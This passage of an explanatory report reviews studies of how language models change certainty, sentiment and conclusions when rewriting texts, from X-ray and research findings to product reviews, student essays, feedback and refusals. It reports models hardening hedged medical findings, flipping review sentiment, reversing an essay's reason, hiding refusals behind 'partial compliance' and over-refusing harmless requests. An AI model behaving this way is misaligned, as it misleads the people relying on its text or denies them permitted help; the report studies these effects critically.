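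Belem and colleagues tested larger models from three companies on news-style and X-ray paraphrases, and these models still changed how certain the findings sounded. In this table, the share of rewrites that expressed less certainty is the total distortion rate minus the share that expressed more.

| Model | News style, stronger | News style, weaker | X-ray, stronger | X-ray, weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
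| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

The larger Claude models strengthened fewer findings in news style. GPT-5.4 weakened twice as many findings as it strengthened, so telling it to sound more cautious would probably make its news rewrites worse. The researchers ran these tests between March and May 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

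People change the certainty of research findings too. The same judge found a change in 23.9 percent of the sentences journalists had written about these findings, compared with 44 to 75 percent for the five main models. Belem and colleagues warn that this is not a controlled comparison, because the journalists had other goals and often more context. The 23.9 percent may also understate how often journalists change certainty, because the researchers used only findings that raters had scored as a close match to the news sentence. That could have removed the loosest human versions, while the models' versions were not filtered this way.

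### Five rewrites in a row

A finding can pass through several texts before anyone acts on it, such as a report, a referral letter and a message to the patient. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output, five times in all, and compared every version with the original.

The share of X-ray sentences that had become more certain kept growing with repeated rewriting. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 20 percent after one rewrite to 40 percent after five. The share that had become less certain hardly moved. In one series of rewrites, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became a statement that they "may be present" and then that they "are present". In another, a shadow that "could represent" early pneumonia became one that "suggested" it, and later evidence of it. A check that compared each version only with the one before might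 accept several such changes, so checks should compare each version with the original.

For research findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. The X-ray sentences had about three times as many hedges per 100 words, which left the models more to remove. But the researchers had chosen many of those sentences for their hedges, so the change might grow less with an ordinary set of X-ray reports.

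### Tested explanations and guesses

Shorter rewrites gained certainty more often, possibly because dropping a hedge saves words. But several models still strengthened about 45 to 55 percent of the findings they rewrote in news style when the new sentence was within one word of the original length.

Random word choice doesn't explain the distortion either, because it increased when the models always picked the most probable next word. A third possible explanation is that hedged sentences have more room to become stronger. Belem and colleagues tested this by comparing the least certain quarter of the research findings with the most certain quarter. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50 to 75 percent of the least certain findings, whereas the five models weakened 20 to 50 percent of the most certain ones. If room to change were the whole explanation, the two ranges should be similar.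 The researchers also asked the models whether they believed each claim, and found no meaningful link between the answers and whether the models strengthened or weakened the claim.

The remaining explanations are conjecture. Models may have learned a confident tone from science journalism, but this can't account for changes in plain paraphrases. They may reuse the wording of general scientific claims that were common in their training data, which they couldn't do with an observation about one patient. Training on human ratings may also reward decisive answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that a preference for confident phrases appeared after such training, but they studied models answering questions, not rewriting texts.

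### Broader conclusions in research summaries

A summary can also overstate a finding by widening the group or the period that it covers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of them based on abstracts and 600 on full medical articles. They looked for three changes:

- from a result about a specified group to a claim about a whole category, such as "statins reduce" heart attacks;
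- from the past tense to the present, as when a treatment that "was safe" in a trial becomes one that "is safe";
- from a description to a recommendation.

One trial found that a weekly dose of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they also took metformin or basal insulin. Llama 3.3 70B summarized this as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the dose, the comparison with placebo and the 26-week period. A doctor who relied on the summary might expect the drug to work as well over years of treatment, which the trial's conclusion does not cover.

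Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained at least one broad conclusion of these kinds. Peters and Chin-Yee found many more in the summaries, and an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies usually made matters worse:

| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, simple request | Summaries with a broad conclusion, told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
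| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

None of the Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts. The researchers also compared the models' summaries of the full articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical newsletter. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. If 20 percent of the experts' summaries contained a broad conclusion, for example, about 55 percent of the models' summaries would, which is less than 4.85 times as many.

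The study did not test whether the broader conclusions were true, and it counted a change of tense alone as broadening a conclusion. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether readers respond to such differences. In it, 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated differently worded research conclusions on scales from 1 to 5. Compared with a bare claim such as "statins reduce the risk", the past tense lowered ratings of how widely a finding applied by 0.36 points, and "might" or "the study suggests" lowered them by 0.30. Hedged claims also seemed slightly less credible. These effects are small, and the raters did not have to act on the claims.

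In the same study, people and models chose the wording that would best report a solid but moderate result. Only 6 percent of people chose the claim with no hedge, while ChatGPT-5 chose it 52 percent of the time. That fits the guess that some models tend towards decisive language, but DeepSeek mostly chose "the study suggests", as people did.

This follow-up did not repeat the summary experiment. The whole-document test by Belem and colleagues comes closer, and its models also strengthened claims in abstracts 3 to 11 times as often as they weakened them. Its results differ from those of the 2025 study on two points. Earlier Claude models hardly broadened any conclusions in the 2025 study, but Claude Haiku 4.5 had the most lopsided result of the five models in the newer test. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that the least random setting reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 percent, while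 Belem and colleagues found more distortion at that setting. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so an organisation would have to test the setting on its own texts.

The source itself may also overstate its findings. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result. In six journals, the claim was stronger in the abstract and the conclusion than in the discussion. A model that receives only the abstract can therefore preserve its level of certainty and still overstate the finding. Jang, Lee and Choi (2026), in *SciZoom*, also found 23 percent less hedging in machine-learning papers written after ChatGPT's release than in earlier ones, though a comparison of two periods can't show that language models caused the fall.

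### Hedges added to a firm verdict

Models also make claims less certain. One article said that longer exercise sessions were "recommended" as fitness improves, and a model's version began "It is suggested". Belem and colleagues measured how often this happens, but they didn't test how it affects readers. The experiments on readers mostly use hedges that researchers wrote or placed themselves, so they test only how the text affects what readers do.

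Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asking 404 people yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from an imaginary AI search engine that was right half the time. For some, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Others saw impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but".

| | No hedges | "I'm not sure, but" | Impersonal hedges |
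|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

The differences between impersonal hedges and no hedges were not statistically significant. People who never saw the AI did best, with 74.2 percent correct.

Hedges improved accuracy because they made people doubt wrong answers, and this AI gave many. A renderer that hedges a correct verdict causes a different problem. Among people who saw first-person hedges, a hedge on a correct answer lowered their accuracy from 92.2 to 89.2 percent, while a hedge on a wrong answer raised it from 43.6 to 52.0. If p is the share of answers that are right, random hedging breaks even when

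3.0 × p = 8.4 × (1 − p)

which gives a p of about 74 percent. Above that, the hedges would do more harm than good. For impersonal hedges the losses and gains were 11.7 and 15.2 points, so the limit is about 57 percent. A lender's rules should produce the right verdict far more often than that, and the caveats in letters are usually impersonal. This is only a rough estimate, because Kim and colleagues had not planned this part of the analysis in advance, and readers might react differently to a more reliable system.

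Zhou and colleagues hid the answers, so people had only the wording to go on when they decided whether to rely on the AI. Kim and colleagues cite this work as evidence that confident first-person phrases can make people rely on an AI too much. The phrases would probably matter less to readers of a real letter, who have other information to go on.

Newer work suggests that hedges help when they appear in the right places. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle game in which an AI had picked pieces from a partner's description. The researchers kept the AI's choices the same but varied what participants could see, including the AI's message. With the original messages, people accepted 78 percent of the wrong moves. When the messages described the piece exactly and hedged the wrong moves, people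 accepted 36 percent of the wrong moves and still accepted 74 percent of the correct ones. The better descriptions account for part of that improvement.

The researchers could place those hedges well because they knew which moves were wrong. When they instead relied on the model's uncertainty, which barely separated right moves from wrong ones, the hedges could do more harm than good. A renderer is usually in an even weaker position because it has only the record and cannot check whether the verdict is mistaken, so any hedge it adds beyond those in the record is placed almost at random.

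All these experiments used quick judgments in artificial tasks. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, points out that records of such conversations show what users write next but mostly not what they later decide.

### When a changed hedge reverses an action

A reader who must choose between two actions often has a threshold, a probability above which one action becomes the better choice. Suppose that a doctor can give antibiotics for pneumonia now or wait for another test. In invented units, needless treatment does 3 units of harm, and delaying treatment that the patient needs does 2. If p is the chance of pneumonia, treating now is better when

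2 × p > 3 × (1 − p)

which means when p is above 60 percent. The result depends on what chance the doctor infers from the report:

| Original report | Rewritten report | Chance the doctor infers | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "may be pneumonia" | "is pneumonia" | 40%, then 95% | treats instead of waiting |
| "is pneumonia" | "may be pneumonia" | 95%, then 40% | waits instead of treating |
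| "is probably pneumonia" | "could well be pneumonia" | 65%, then 55% | waits instead of treating |
| "is pneumonia" | "is probably pneumonia" | 95%, then 65% | treats in both cases |

Removing or adding a hedge can reverse the treatment decision. As with the wrong wind speeds in the harbour forecast, this happens only when the change crosses the threshold. The 10-point drop in the third row crosses it, but the 30-point drop in the fourth row does not.

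Doctors also differ in their thresholds. If 20 out of 100 have a threshold between 55 and 65 percent, the rewrite in the third row changes the decisions of those 20 but not of the other 80. The drift for treating now is then −20 percentage points, even though every doctor's estimate fell by the same amount. A small average effect in an experiment can likewise come from a few readers who changed their minds completely.

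A hedge added to a firm verdict is most likely to change what readers do when they have little to lose by acting. The woman with the car loan might believe, after reading the plain denial, that the lender has a 2 percent chance of changing its mind. If the caveat about an automated system raises that to 15 percent, she would phone the lender, since a call takes only a few minutes, but she would not sign the contract for the car unless she were almost certain of the money. The added hedge is therefore much more likely to waste her time than to make her act as though the loan had been approved.

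## Reviews, essays and feedback summarised, edited or softened

Some verdicts are recorded only in prose, not in a table or database. A customer writes that she is sending a tablet back, a student argues that the country isn't ready for self-driving cars, or a reviewer calls a job application weak. If a language model summarises, edits or softens the text, the new version can be checked only against the original, which may mix praise with criticism and may not reach its verdict until the last line.

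### Product reviews that changed sentiment

Amazon began testing AI summaries of customer reviews in summer 2023. Each summary opens with "Customers say" and covers themes that several buyers mentioned, according to *First Impressions* (2026), a study of how the placement of such summaries affects shoppers. Someone who reads only the summary cannot tell whether it is more favourable than the reviews.

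Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, tested a simpler case, with one review and one summary. The team, at the University of California San Diego, had six models summarise 1,000 long Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o mini then labelled every original and every summary as positive, neutral or negative. A summary counted as changed if its label differed from that of the original. These are the percentages that changed:

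| Model | Reviews | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5 | 21.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9 | 22.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0 | 24.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8 | 45.9 |
| Phi-3 mini | 34.5 | 26.2 |
| Average | 22.4 | 30.5 |

UC San Diego's news article *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that the sentiment of reviews changed in 26.5 percent of cases. That is close to the average for reviews and interviews combined, 26.4 percent. The average for reviews alone is 22.4 percent.

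Some of these changes are probably labelling errors. Alessa and colleagues told the paper's peer reviewers that, in a test on 500 reviews, GPT-4o mini's labels matched the customers' own star ratings 92 percent of the time. If it mislabelled 8 percent of the reviews and, independently, 8 percent of the summaries, about 15 percent of the pairs would get different labels even if every summary were perfect, which is about the rate for the two Llama models. Labelling errors probably account for fewer changes than that, because when GPT-4o mini mislabels a review, it is likely to mislabel the summary in the same way.

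A good summary can also get a different label from the original review. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), includes a review of a Samsung tablet. The customer likes the apps and wallpapers, complains about the storage, connection and battery, and is returning the tablet. GPT-4o mini labelled the review neutral and GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary of it negative, so the pair counted as a change. But the summary mentions the praise, the main complaints and the return. Since the customer is returning the tablet, "negative" seems a better label than "neutral".

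The models did not generally make reviews sound better, either. The earlier version breaks down the changes for four of the six models, and only about 4 percent of their review summaries became positive. Between 7 and 24 percent became less favourable, mostly by going from positive to neutral. This may be partly because most Amazon reviews are already positive, so more of them can move down than up.

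Summaries can also lose a verdict that comes late in a review. The researchers split each review into thirds and measured how similar the summary was to each third. Gemma 3 27B's summary was clearly closer to the opening third than to the middle for 24 percent of reviews, and Qwen3 4B's for 20 percent. For the four older models, the figure was 5 to 8 percent. A customer who opens with praise and ends by returning the product could therefore seem satisfied in the summary.

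Asking a model to preserve the sentiment did not help much. When the prompt told Llama 3 8B to be unbiased and not to alter the sentiment, the share of reviews it changed rose from 14.5 to 15.2 percent. The most effective of the 18 remedies lowered it only to 13.6 percent.

### Seventy shoppers and a 31-point difference

The team also recruited 70 people online and showed them either original reviews or summaries of reviews for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. They used only summaries in which a model had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, participants chose to buy the product 83.7 percent of the time after reading a summary and 52.3 percent of the time after reading an original review.

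The published abstract says that people were "32% more likely" to buy after reading a summary. This is the difference between the rounded figures, 84 and 52, so it is in percentage points. The relative increase is much larger, because 83.7 divided by 52.3 is 1.60, a rise of 60 percent. With the original review in place of a plain baseline, the drift is

drift(buy) = 83.7 − 52.3 = +31.4 percentage points

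This is the most direct evidence so far that a language model's wording can change what people do, because the summaries were real model output and the readers had to make a choice. For the negative reviews, the effect was close to a reversal, since most readers of the summary chose a product the customer had advised against.

However, the researchers deliberately selected the summaries most likely to have an effect, so the 31-point rise in purchases can't be assumed to apply to AI summaries in general. Only about 4 percent of the review summaries from the four older models had become positive. If each of those raised purchases by 31 points and the rest had no effect, the average increase would be a little over 1 point. It could be smaller, or even negative, because the more common change, from positive to neutral, might put buyers off.

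Besides differing in sentiment, the summaries were shorter and less detailed than the originals, and some people may find a short, tidy text more persuasive. A third group that read accurate summaries of the same reviews would have shown how much of the 31 points came from the changed sentiment. One peer reviewer also objected that the researchers had not compared the models with human summarisers. Alessa and colleagues replied that people could not summarise reviews on that scale, so the practical question is whether the models' errors are acceptable.

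The choices were also hypothetical. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, participants had to choose between two manufacturers of the same kind of product. If so, 52 percent is about what one would expect from people with no preference, and it doesn't mean that half of them wanted a product with a poor review. The published statistics imply roughly 700 choices, about ten per person. The significance test treated these as independent, so the result is a little less certain than it looks, though a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

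Participants were willing to pay only 4.5 percent more for a product after reading the altered summary, but the effect on their choices could still be large. When two kettles seem about equally good, making one slightly more appealing can change which one a person buys, as with the doctor whose estimate was close to the treatment threshold. Abeer Alessa, the paper's first author, told UC San Diego that the effect could be much more extreme when more is at stake. It could also be smaller, because people might read the original more carefully before an expensive purchase.

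### Letting a model write an essay

A writer who uses a language model knows what they meant to say and can check the result, unlike a shopper reading a summary, who has usually never seen the original. This should make distortion less likely. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) ran two studies of essays to find out what happens in practice.

For the first, 100 people in the United States wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 to write alone and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of the 55, 28 used it sparingly, for example to look something up or get advice, and 27 had it write a large part of the essay. GPT-4o then classified each essay as arguing that money leads to happiness, that it doesn't, or neither.

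The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among the 27 heavy users of a language model than among the people who wrote without one. This appears to be a relative increase, for example from 40 to 68 percent. The light users' essays resembled those of the people who wrote without a language model.

The result doesn't establish that GPT-4o mini changed anyone's verdict, because the writers had not recorded one before they started. Some may have had no firm opinion and accepted whatever the model suggested. People also chose how much to use it, and those with weaker views on money and happiness may have been more willing to let it write. Random assignment doesn't rule this out, because the comparison leaves out the 28 light users.

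The heavy users' own ratings are more relevant to a model that is only asked to put a decision into words. They rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote alone rated theirs, but they were about as satisfied. So a writer's approval may be poor evidence that a text still expresses what the writer thinks.

### Asking a model only to edit

The second study did have a fixed verdict. In 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, 86 university students had each written an essay for or against self-driving cars, received comments from a human expert and revised the essay. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with one of five instructions:

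- improve the essay in general;
- make only the necessary corrections;
- fix the grammar without changing the content;
- finish the essay;
- expand on its ideas.

Each student had already stated a position in the draft, and the student's own revision showed how much a person would change after the same comments. The second and third instructions are closest to asking the model only to put a decision into words, because the others encourage it to add content.

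The researchers compared the drafts using software that converts each text into coordinates, so that texts with similar content lie close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction. The shifts were largest when the models had to finish or expand an essay, but were also considerable when the models were told to correct only what was necessary or fix the grammar. Even the minimal edits removed 31 to 56 percent of the pronouns and increased the number of adjectives by 40 to 87 percent.

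These measurements reflect style as well as meaning, so an essay that lost every "I think" would move some distance even if it still argued for the same side. The researchers report that models frequently changed the students' conclusions too, but they give examples rather than a count. The expert's comments may also have caused some of the changes, since a model told to fix only the grammar but also shown advice about weak arguments has conflicting instructions. But the comments can't explain the overall pattern, because the models made larger changes without them.

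### A grammar edit that reversed a reason

One student ended an essay by arguing that the country should wait. Claude Haiku, under the instruction to fix the grammar, changed the passage in three ways:

| | Student's draft | Claude Haiku's edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" |
| Conclusion | "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars" | "America is not ready for self-driving cars" |
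| Condition | none | until the cars can be introduced efficiently |

The student's reason is that the benefits are no greater than the drawbacks, which supports the conclusion that America should wait. In the edited version, the drawbacks are no greater than the benefits. That would normally be a reason to go ahead, but the conclusion is still that America should wait.

The draft's grammar needed no correction. Claude Haiku may have been replacing "perks" and "cons" with more formal words. The usual phrase for arguing against something is "the drawbacks outweigh the benefits", and using it while keeping the student's "do not" would produce exactly this error. This is only a guess, since one sentence isn't enough to show how the model made the error.

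The other two changes are easier to miss. Dropping "perhaps" makes the conclusion firmer, just as dropping a hedge turned a possible lung disease into a definite one. The added condition makes the student sound like a supporter of self-driving cars who wants a better plan for introducing them. The edit would pass a check for the words "not ready". A newspaper reader might take the reversed reason for a slip or conclude that the writer basically approves of the technology. The study had no such readers, so it covers only how editing changed the student's verdict.

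A model can also keep the conclusion and remove the arguments against it. In an introduction, another student listed four points in favour of self-driving cars and four against, and concluded that the benefits were greater. GPT-5 mini's general revision kept all four advantages but replaced the objections with a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. The revised essay takes the same side, but a reader can't tell that the student had considered the loss of business in other industries, or situations in which a car is not equipped to make a decision.

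Abdulhai and colleagues also compared peer reviews of the same papers at a large machine-learning conference in 2026. They found that reviews a detection program classed as AI-generated gave scores a full point higher on average. But a reviewer who lets a model write the review may also be letting it judge the paper, so the higher scores could come from a more generous verdict rather than from the wording.

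### A positive summary after harsh criticism

People sometimes want a language model to soften a verdict because harsh criticism can discourage the recipient. The rejection letters for loans and jobs already used more positive words than negative ones, but no applicants read them. *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (Yang, Uhde and colleagues, 2025) tested softening with readers by adding a kind summary to unchanged criticism.

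Researchers asked 137 people to write a 250-word cover letter for a job in social media marketing. Three days later, the participants received feedback and revised their letters. GPT-4 had written the criticism of each letter, on instructions to be a strict reviewer and use a harsh tone. Half the participants also got a summary at the end that presented the same criticism more positively. Each participant also received a randomly assigned overall rating, either high or low.

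People who got the positive summary accepted the criticism more readily, felt more competent and more in control, and considered the feedback and the reviewer fairer. But the summary had no significant effect on how much effort they put into their revisions. People with a low rating revised more, even though the rating had nothing to do with the quality of their letters.

Kind wording therefore changed how people felt about the verdict, but it did not clearly change what they did. The study could have missed a small effect, because each combination of summary and rating had only about 34 participants. The task was also a writing exercise for a study, and someone revising an application for a job they wanted might react differently.

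It may also matter whether the summary replaces the original or is added to it. Yang and colleagues left the harsh criticism in full and put the positive version after it, so everyone could see what was wrong with their letter. In the purchase experiment, the summary replaced the review. A teacher who uses a language model to soften comments on an essay and sends only the softened version is closer to the purchase experiment, and the student might not find out that the main argument doesn't work.

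### When another language model reads the verdict

The reader of a verdict may also be a language model that has to act on it. Liu, Tomori and colleagues studied this with machine translation in *Feedback as an Interface* (2026). One model translated a sentence from parliamentary records, and an evaluator model gave the translation a score out of 100 and usually some comments. A third model rewrote the comments, and the translator then used the rewritten comments to revise its translation. In this report's terms, the evaluator's judgment is the verdict, the rewriting model is the renderer and the translator is the reader.

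The third model had to preserve the score, the main problem and the recommendation. The researchers separately varied the feedback's tone (positive, neutral or negative), layout and amount of detail. Their main result concerns detail. In one example, a German text described heart disease as a greater cause of death than all others combined, but the translation read "more than any other single factor". Both the short and the long feedback gave the translation 75 points, identified the mistake and recommended correcting it. The long version also explained what the translator had got right and why the wrong phrase weakened the meaning.

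The extra explanation made the revisions worse. Revised translations averaged 83.30 on an automatic quality measure after short feedback and 80.67 after long feedback. Short feedback did better in all 42 combinations of translator and language pair. The first drafts averaged 83.46 across the full collection, so short feedback was better mainly because it did less damage. Asking for a second attempt without feedback brought a small improvement.

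One possible reason is that each extra remark prompts the translator to change something else, including phrases that were already good. The short version also leaves out information, so the versions differ in more than wording. The seven models had between 7 and about 27 billion parameters, and larger ones may be better at ignoring minor comments. Still, translators given the same score and recommendation produced different translations, which makes this a case of rendering drift where the reader is a machine.

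Small differences in how binding a text sounds can also affect what a model does. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) had seven models play two games in imaginary groups of four. In the first, each player takes 0 to 30 tokens from a shared supply that can run out. In the second, each player contributes 0 to 30 tokens, and everyone loses their contribution if the total is below 60.

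The prompt contained a number already filled in as the model's choice, such as 18, followed by one of four sentences. The most permissive one told the model that the number was only a default and to "select whatever number you prefer". The one closest to an instruction began with "The system suggests", though it also left the choice to the model. The researchers measured the effect of the default as

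net pull = P(default number | default shown) − P(default number | no default)

For example, if a model chose 18 with probability 0.30 when the prompt had no default and 0.85 when 18 was filled in as the default, the net pull would be 0.55. This is the drift formula with the no-default prompt as the baseline.

The permissive wording weakened the default's influence in both games. The wording closest to an instruction strengthened it in the first game but not in the second. Some models followed a default closely under one wording and hardly at all under another. The influence was also stronger when the default differed from the number a model would most likely have chosen by itself, so the models weren't just giving answers they would have given anyway.

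The researchers wrote all four sentences themselves, and nobody had judged that 18 was the right number, so the experiment tests only how the text affects its reader. But a renderer could easily introduce the same difference in wording. Suppose a company limits a purchasing agent to spending 500 dollars, and a language model writes the agent's instructions. "The system suggests 500 dollars" and "500 dollars is shown by default" both contain the right figure, but neither makes clear that it is a limit, and an agent that responded like these models might treat the second as easier to override. The effect could be weaker in agents that reason before they act, because the models in the experiment had to answer with only a number.

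## Refusals worded in different ways

A chatbot that refuses a request has also made a decision, which it can word as a flat no, an apology with a reason, or a few vague remarks that never mention a refusal. A lender's rules decide a loan before the language model writes anything, but most chatbots decide and write in the same output, so there is no earlier record of the decision to check. Researchers therefore fix the decision themselves by preparing several refusals of the same request, then compare how people react to them. This tests only how the text affects readers.

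The wording of the refusals a model is trained on can affect whether it refuses a request. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained small models on examples of refused requests. Most of the refusals opened with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then gave a reason. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 40 percent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and it refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. When the researchers removed the stock sentences from the training examples and kept the reasons, it answered 65 percent and still refused at least 94 percent of the harmful requests in each of two tests. A developer who retrains a chatbot just to rephrase its refusals may therefore also change which requests it refuses.

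### Five answers to one question

Suppose an airline tells its chatbot not to give visa advice. A traveller with a six-hour stopover asks whether she needs a visa to change planes. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, distinguish five ways of responding, shown here with invented replies:

| Strategy | Reply to the traveller |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | I can't answer that. |
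| Refusal with explanation | I can't answer that, because visa rules change often and a mistake could make you miss your flight. |
| Redirection | I can't advise you on visas, but I can suggest some websites about planning a long stopover. |
| Partial compliance | Whether travellers need a visa to change planes depends on their nationality, the length of the stop and whether they leave the airport. |
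| Full compliance | Yes. With your passport you need a transit visa, even if you stay inside the airport. |

The researchers count the first four as refusals because none of them gives the person what they asked for. The first three make that clear. The fourth, partial compliance, gives general information but leaves out the specific answer, without any sign that the chatbot is withholding something.

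### How 480 people rated the replies

Zheng and colleagues recruited 480 people in the United States. Each person asked each of four chatbots two questions, one for a harmless purpose and one for a harmful purpose, both supplied by the researchers. For example, someone might ask how vaccines work as a medical student, or as the writer of a speech falsely claiming that they don't. GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance. Half the participants got full answers to their harmless questions and refusals to their harmful ones, and the other half got the reverse. Everyone saw each kind of refusal once and rated every reply on several scales from 1 to 7, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings.

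The researchers report how far each refusal fell short of full compliance. Converted to averages, the results are:

| Strategy | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Refusal with explanation | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.59 | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
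| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

People liked partial compliance much better than the other refusals. Compared with a direct refusal, it cut the loss of satisfaction by 59 percent and the added frustration by 61 percent. Whether the purpose was harmless or harmful hardly affected the ratings.

The questions probably made the open refusals look worse than they would in other settings. All the questions sounded innocent, and one asked about the benefits of a balanced diet. Most people would find it absurd for a chatbot to refuse that, so the ratings mainly reflect reactions to a chatbot that seems overcautious. Participants were also playing a role, and may have cared less about the missing answer than someone who needed it.

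The four refusals differ in content as well as wording. Partial compliance gives some information about the subject and a direct refusal gives none, so people may have preferred partial compliance because it was more useful rather than because it was gentler. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test a version with the same general information plus a sentence such as "I can't tell you whether this applies to you." Redirection is closest to this version because it combines an open refusal with an offer of help, and its satisfaction score was 1.3 points lower than that of partial compliance. But it offers help with a different topic, which may explain part of the gap.

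### Did people know that the chatbot had refused?

Partial compliance was meant to hide the refusal. The researchers describe it as "creating an illusion of compliance", and they prompted GPT-4o not to mention any refusal or limitation. The traveller who gets such a reply could easily think the chatbot has left nothing out. She might decide that a short stop inside the airport is unlikely to need a visa, then learn at check-in that she needs one.

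The best evidence on whether people noticed is how they rated the chatbot's compliance with their request, on a scale from 1 to 7. Partial compliance scored 1.34 points below full compliance, and a direct refusal 4.18 points below. Since no reply could score less than 1, full compliance must have averaged at least about 5.2, so partial compliance averaged between 3.8 and 5.7. People evidently noticed that they had got less than a full answer. But a reader could give a score of 5 either because they realised the chatbot was withholding something or because they thought it had tried to answer and done it badly. Only the first reader would have a clear reason to ask elsewhere.

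The transparency ratings are even less useful as a test of understanding. Participants rated how open the chatbot seemed about its decisions on what to disclose. Partial compliance scored slightly higher than a refusal with an explanation (4.41 against 4.25), even though partial compliance hid the decision to withhold information, while the refusal stated and explained it. Someone who doesn't know that information is missing has no reason to rate a reply lower for hiding it.

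In the published figures, people with a harmless purpose rated partial compliance about half a point more transparent than the explained refusal, while people with a harmful purpose rated it about 0.2 points less transparent. One possible reason is that people with a harmful purpose half expected a refusal and recognised the vague reply as one. If so, the vague reply is most likely to mislead people who had no reason to expect a refusal and would gain the most from looking elsewhere.

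Zheng and colleagues also checked how often chatbots use each strategy. They questioned nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had GPT-4o sort the replies. When the purpose was harmful, partial compliance was the least common kind of refusal. Reward models, which score possible replies during training, often ranked it last too. The researchers consider this a fault, because training then steers models away from the kind of refusal people like best. But ranking partial compliance low is an advantage if people are meant to know when a chatbot has refused. The models tested are more than a year old, so current ones may behave differently.

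### Refusals with and without a reason

Giving a reason seems a more honest way to soften a refusal, since the user can still tell that the request was refused. In the first experiment, adding a reason raised satisfaction from 2.07 to 2.84. But each person saw only one refusal of each kind, and someone who uses a chatbot every day may see the same kind many times.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested repeated refusals with 599 people. Each person read replies to 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. One group saw nine correct answers and nine wrong ones. In the other four groups, two or four of the replies were refusals, and the rest were split equally between correct and wrong answers. The refusals read "I'm unable to answer that question" or nearly the same. In two of these four groups, the refusals also included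 a reason, either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

These are the average satisfaction ratings for the refusals, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Refusals among 18 replies | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason made a clear difference when refusals were rare, but when they were more frequent, the improvement was small and not statistically significant. Nahar and colleagues conclude that an explanation can't make up for a system that keeps failing to answer. Repeated wording is another possible cause. People who saw two refusals read each of the two reasons once, while people who saw four read each reason twice. A sentence that looks like a stock phrase may be less convincing the second time.

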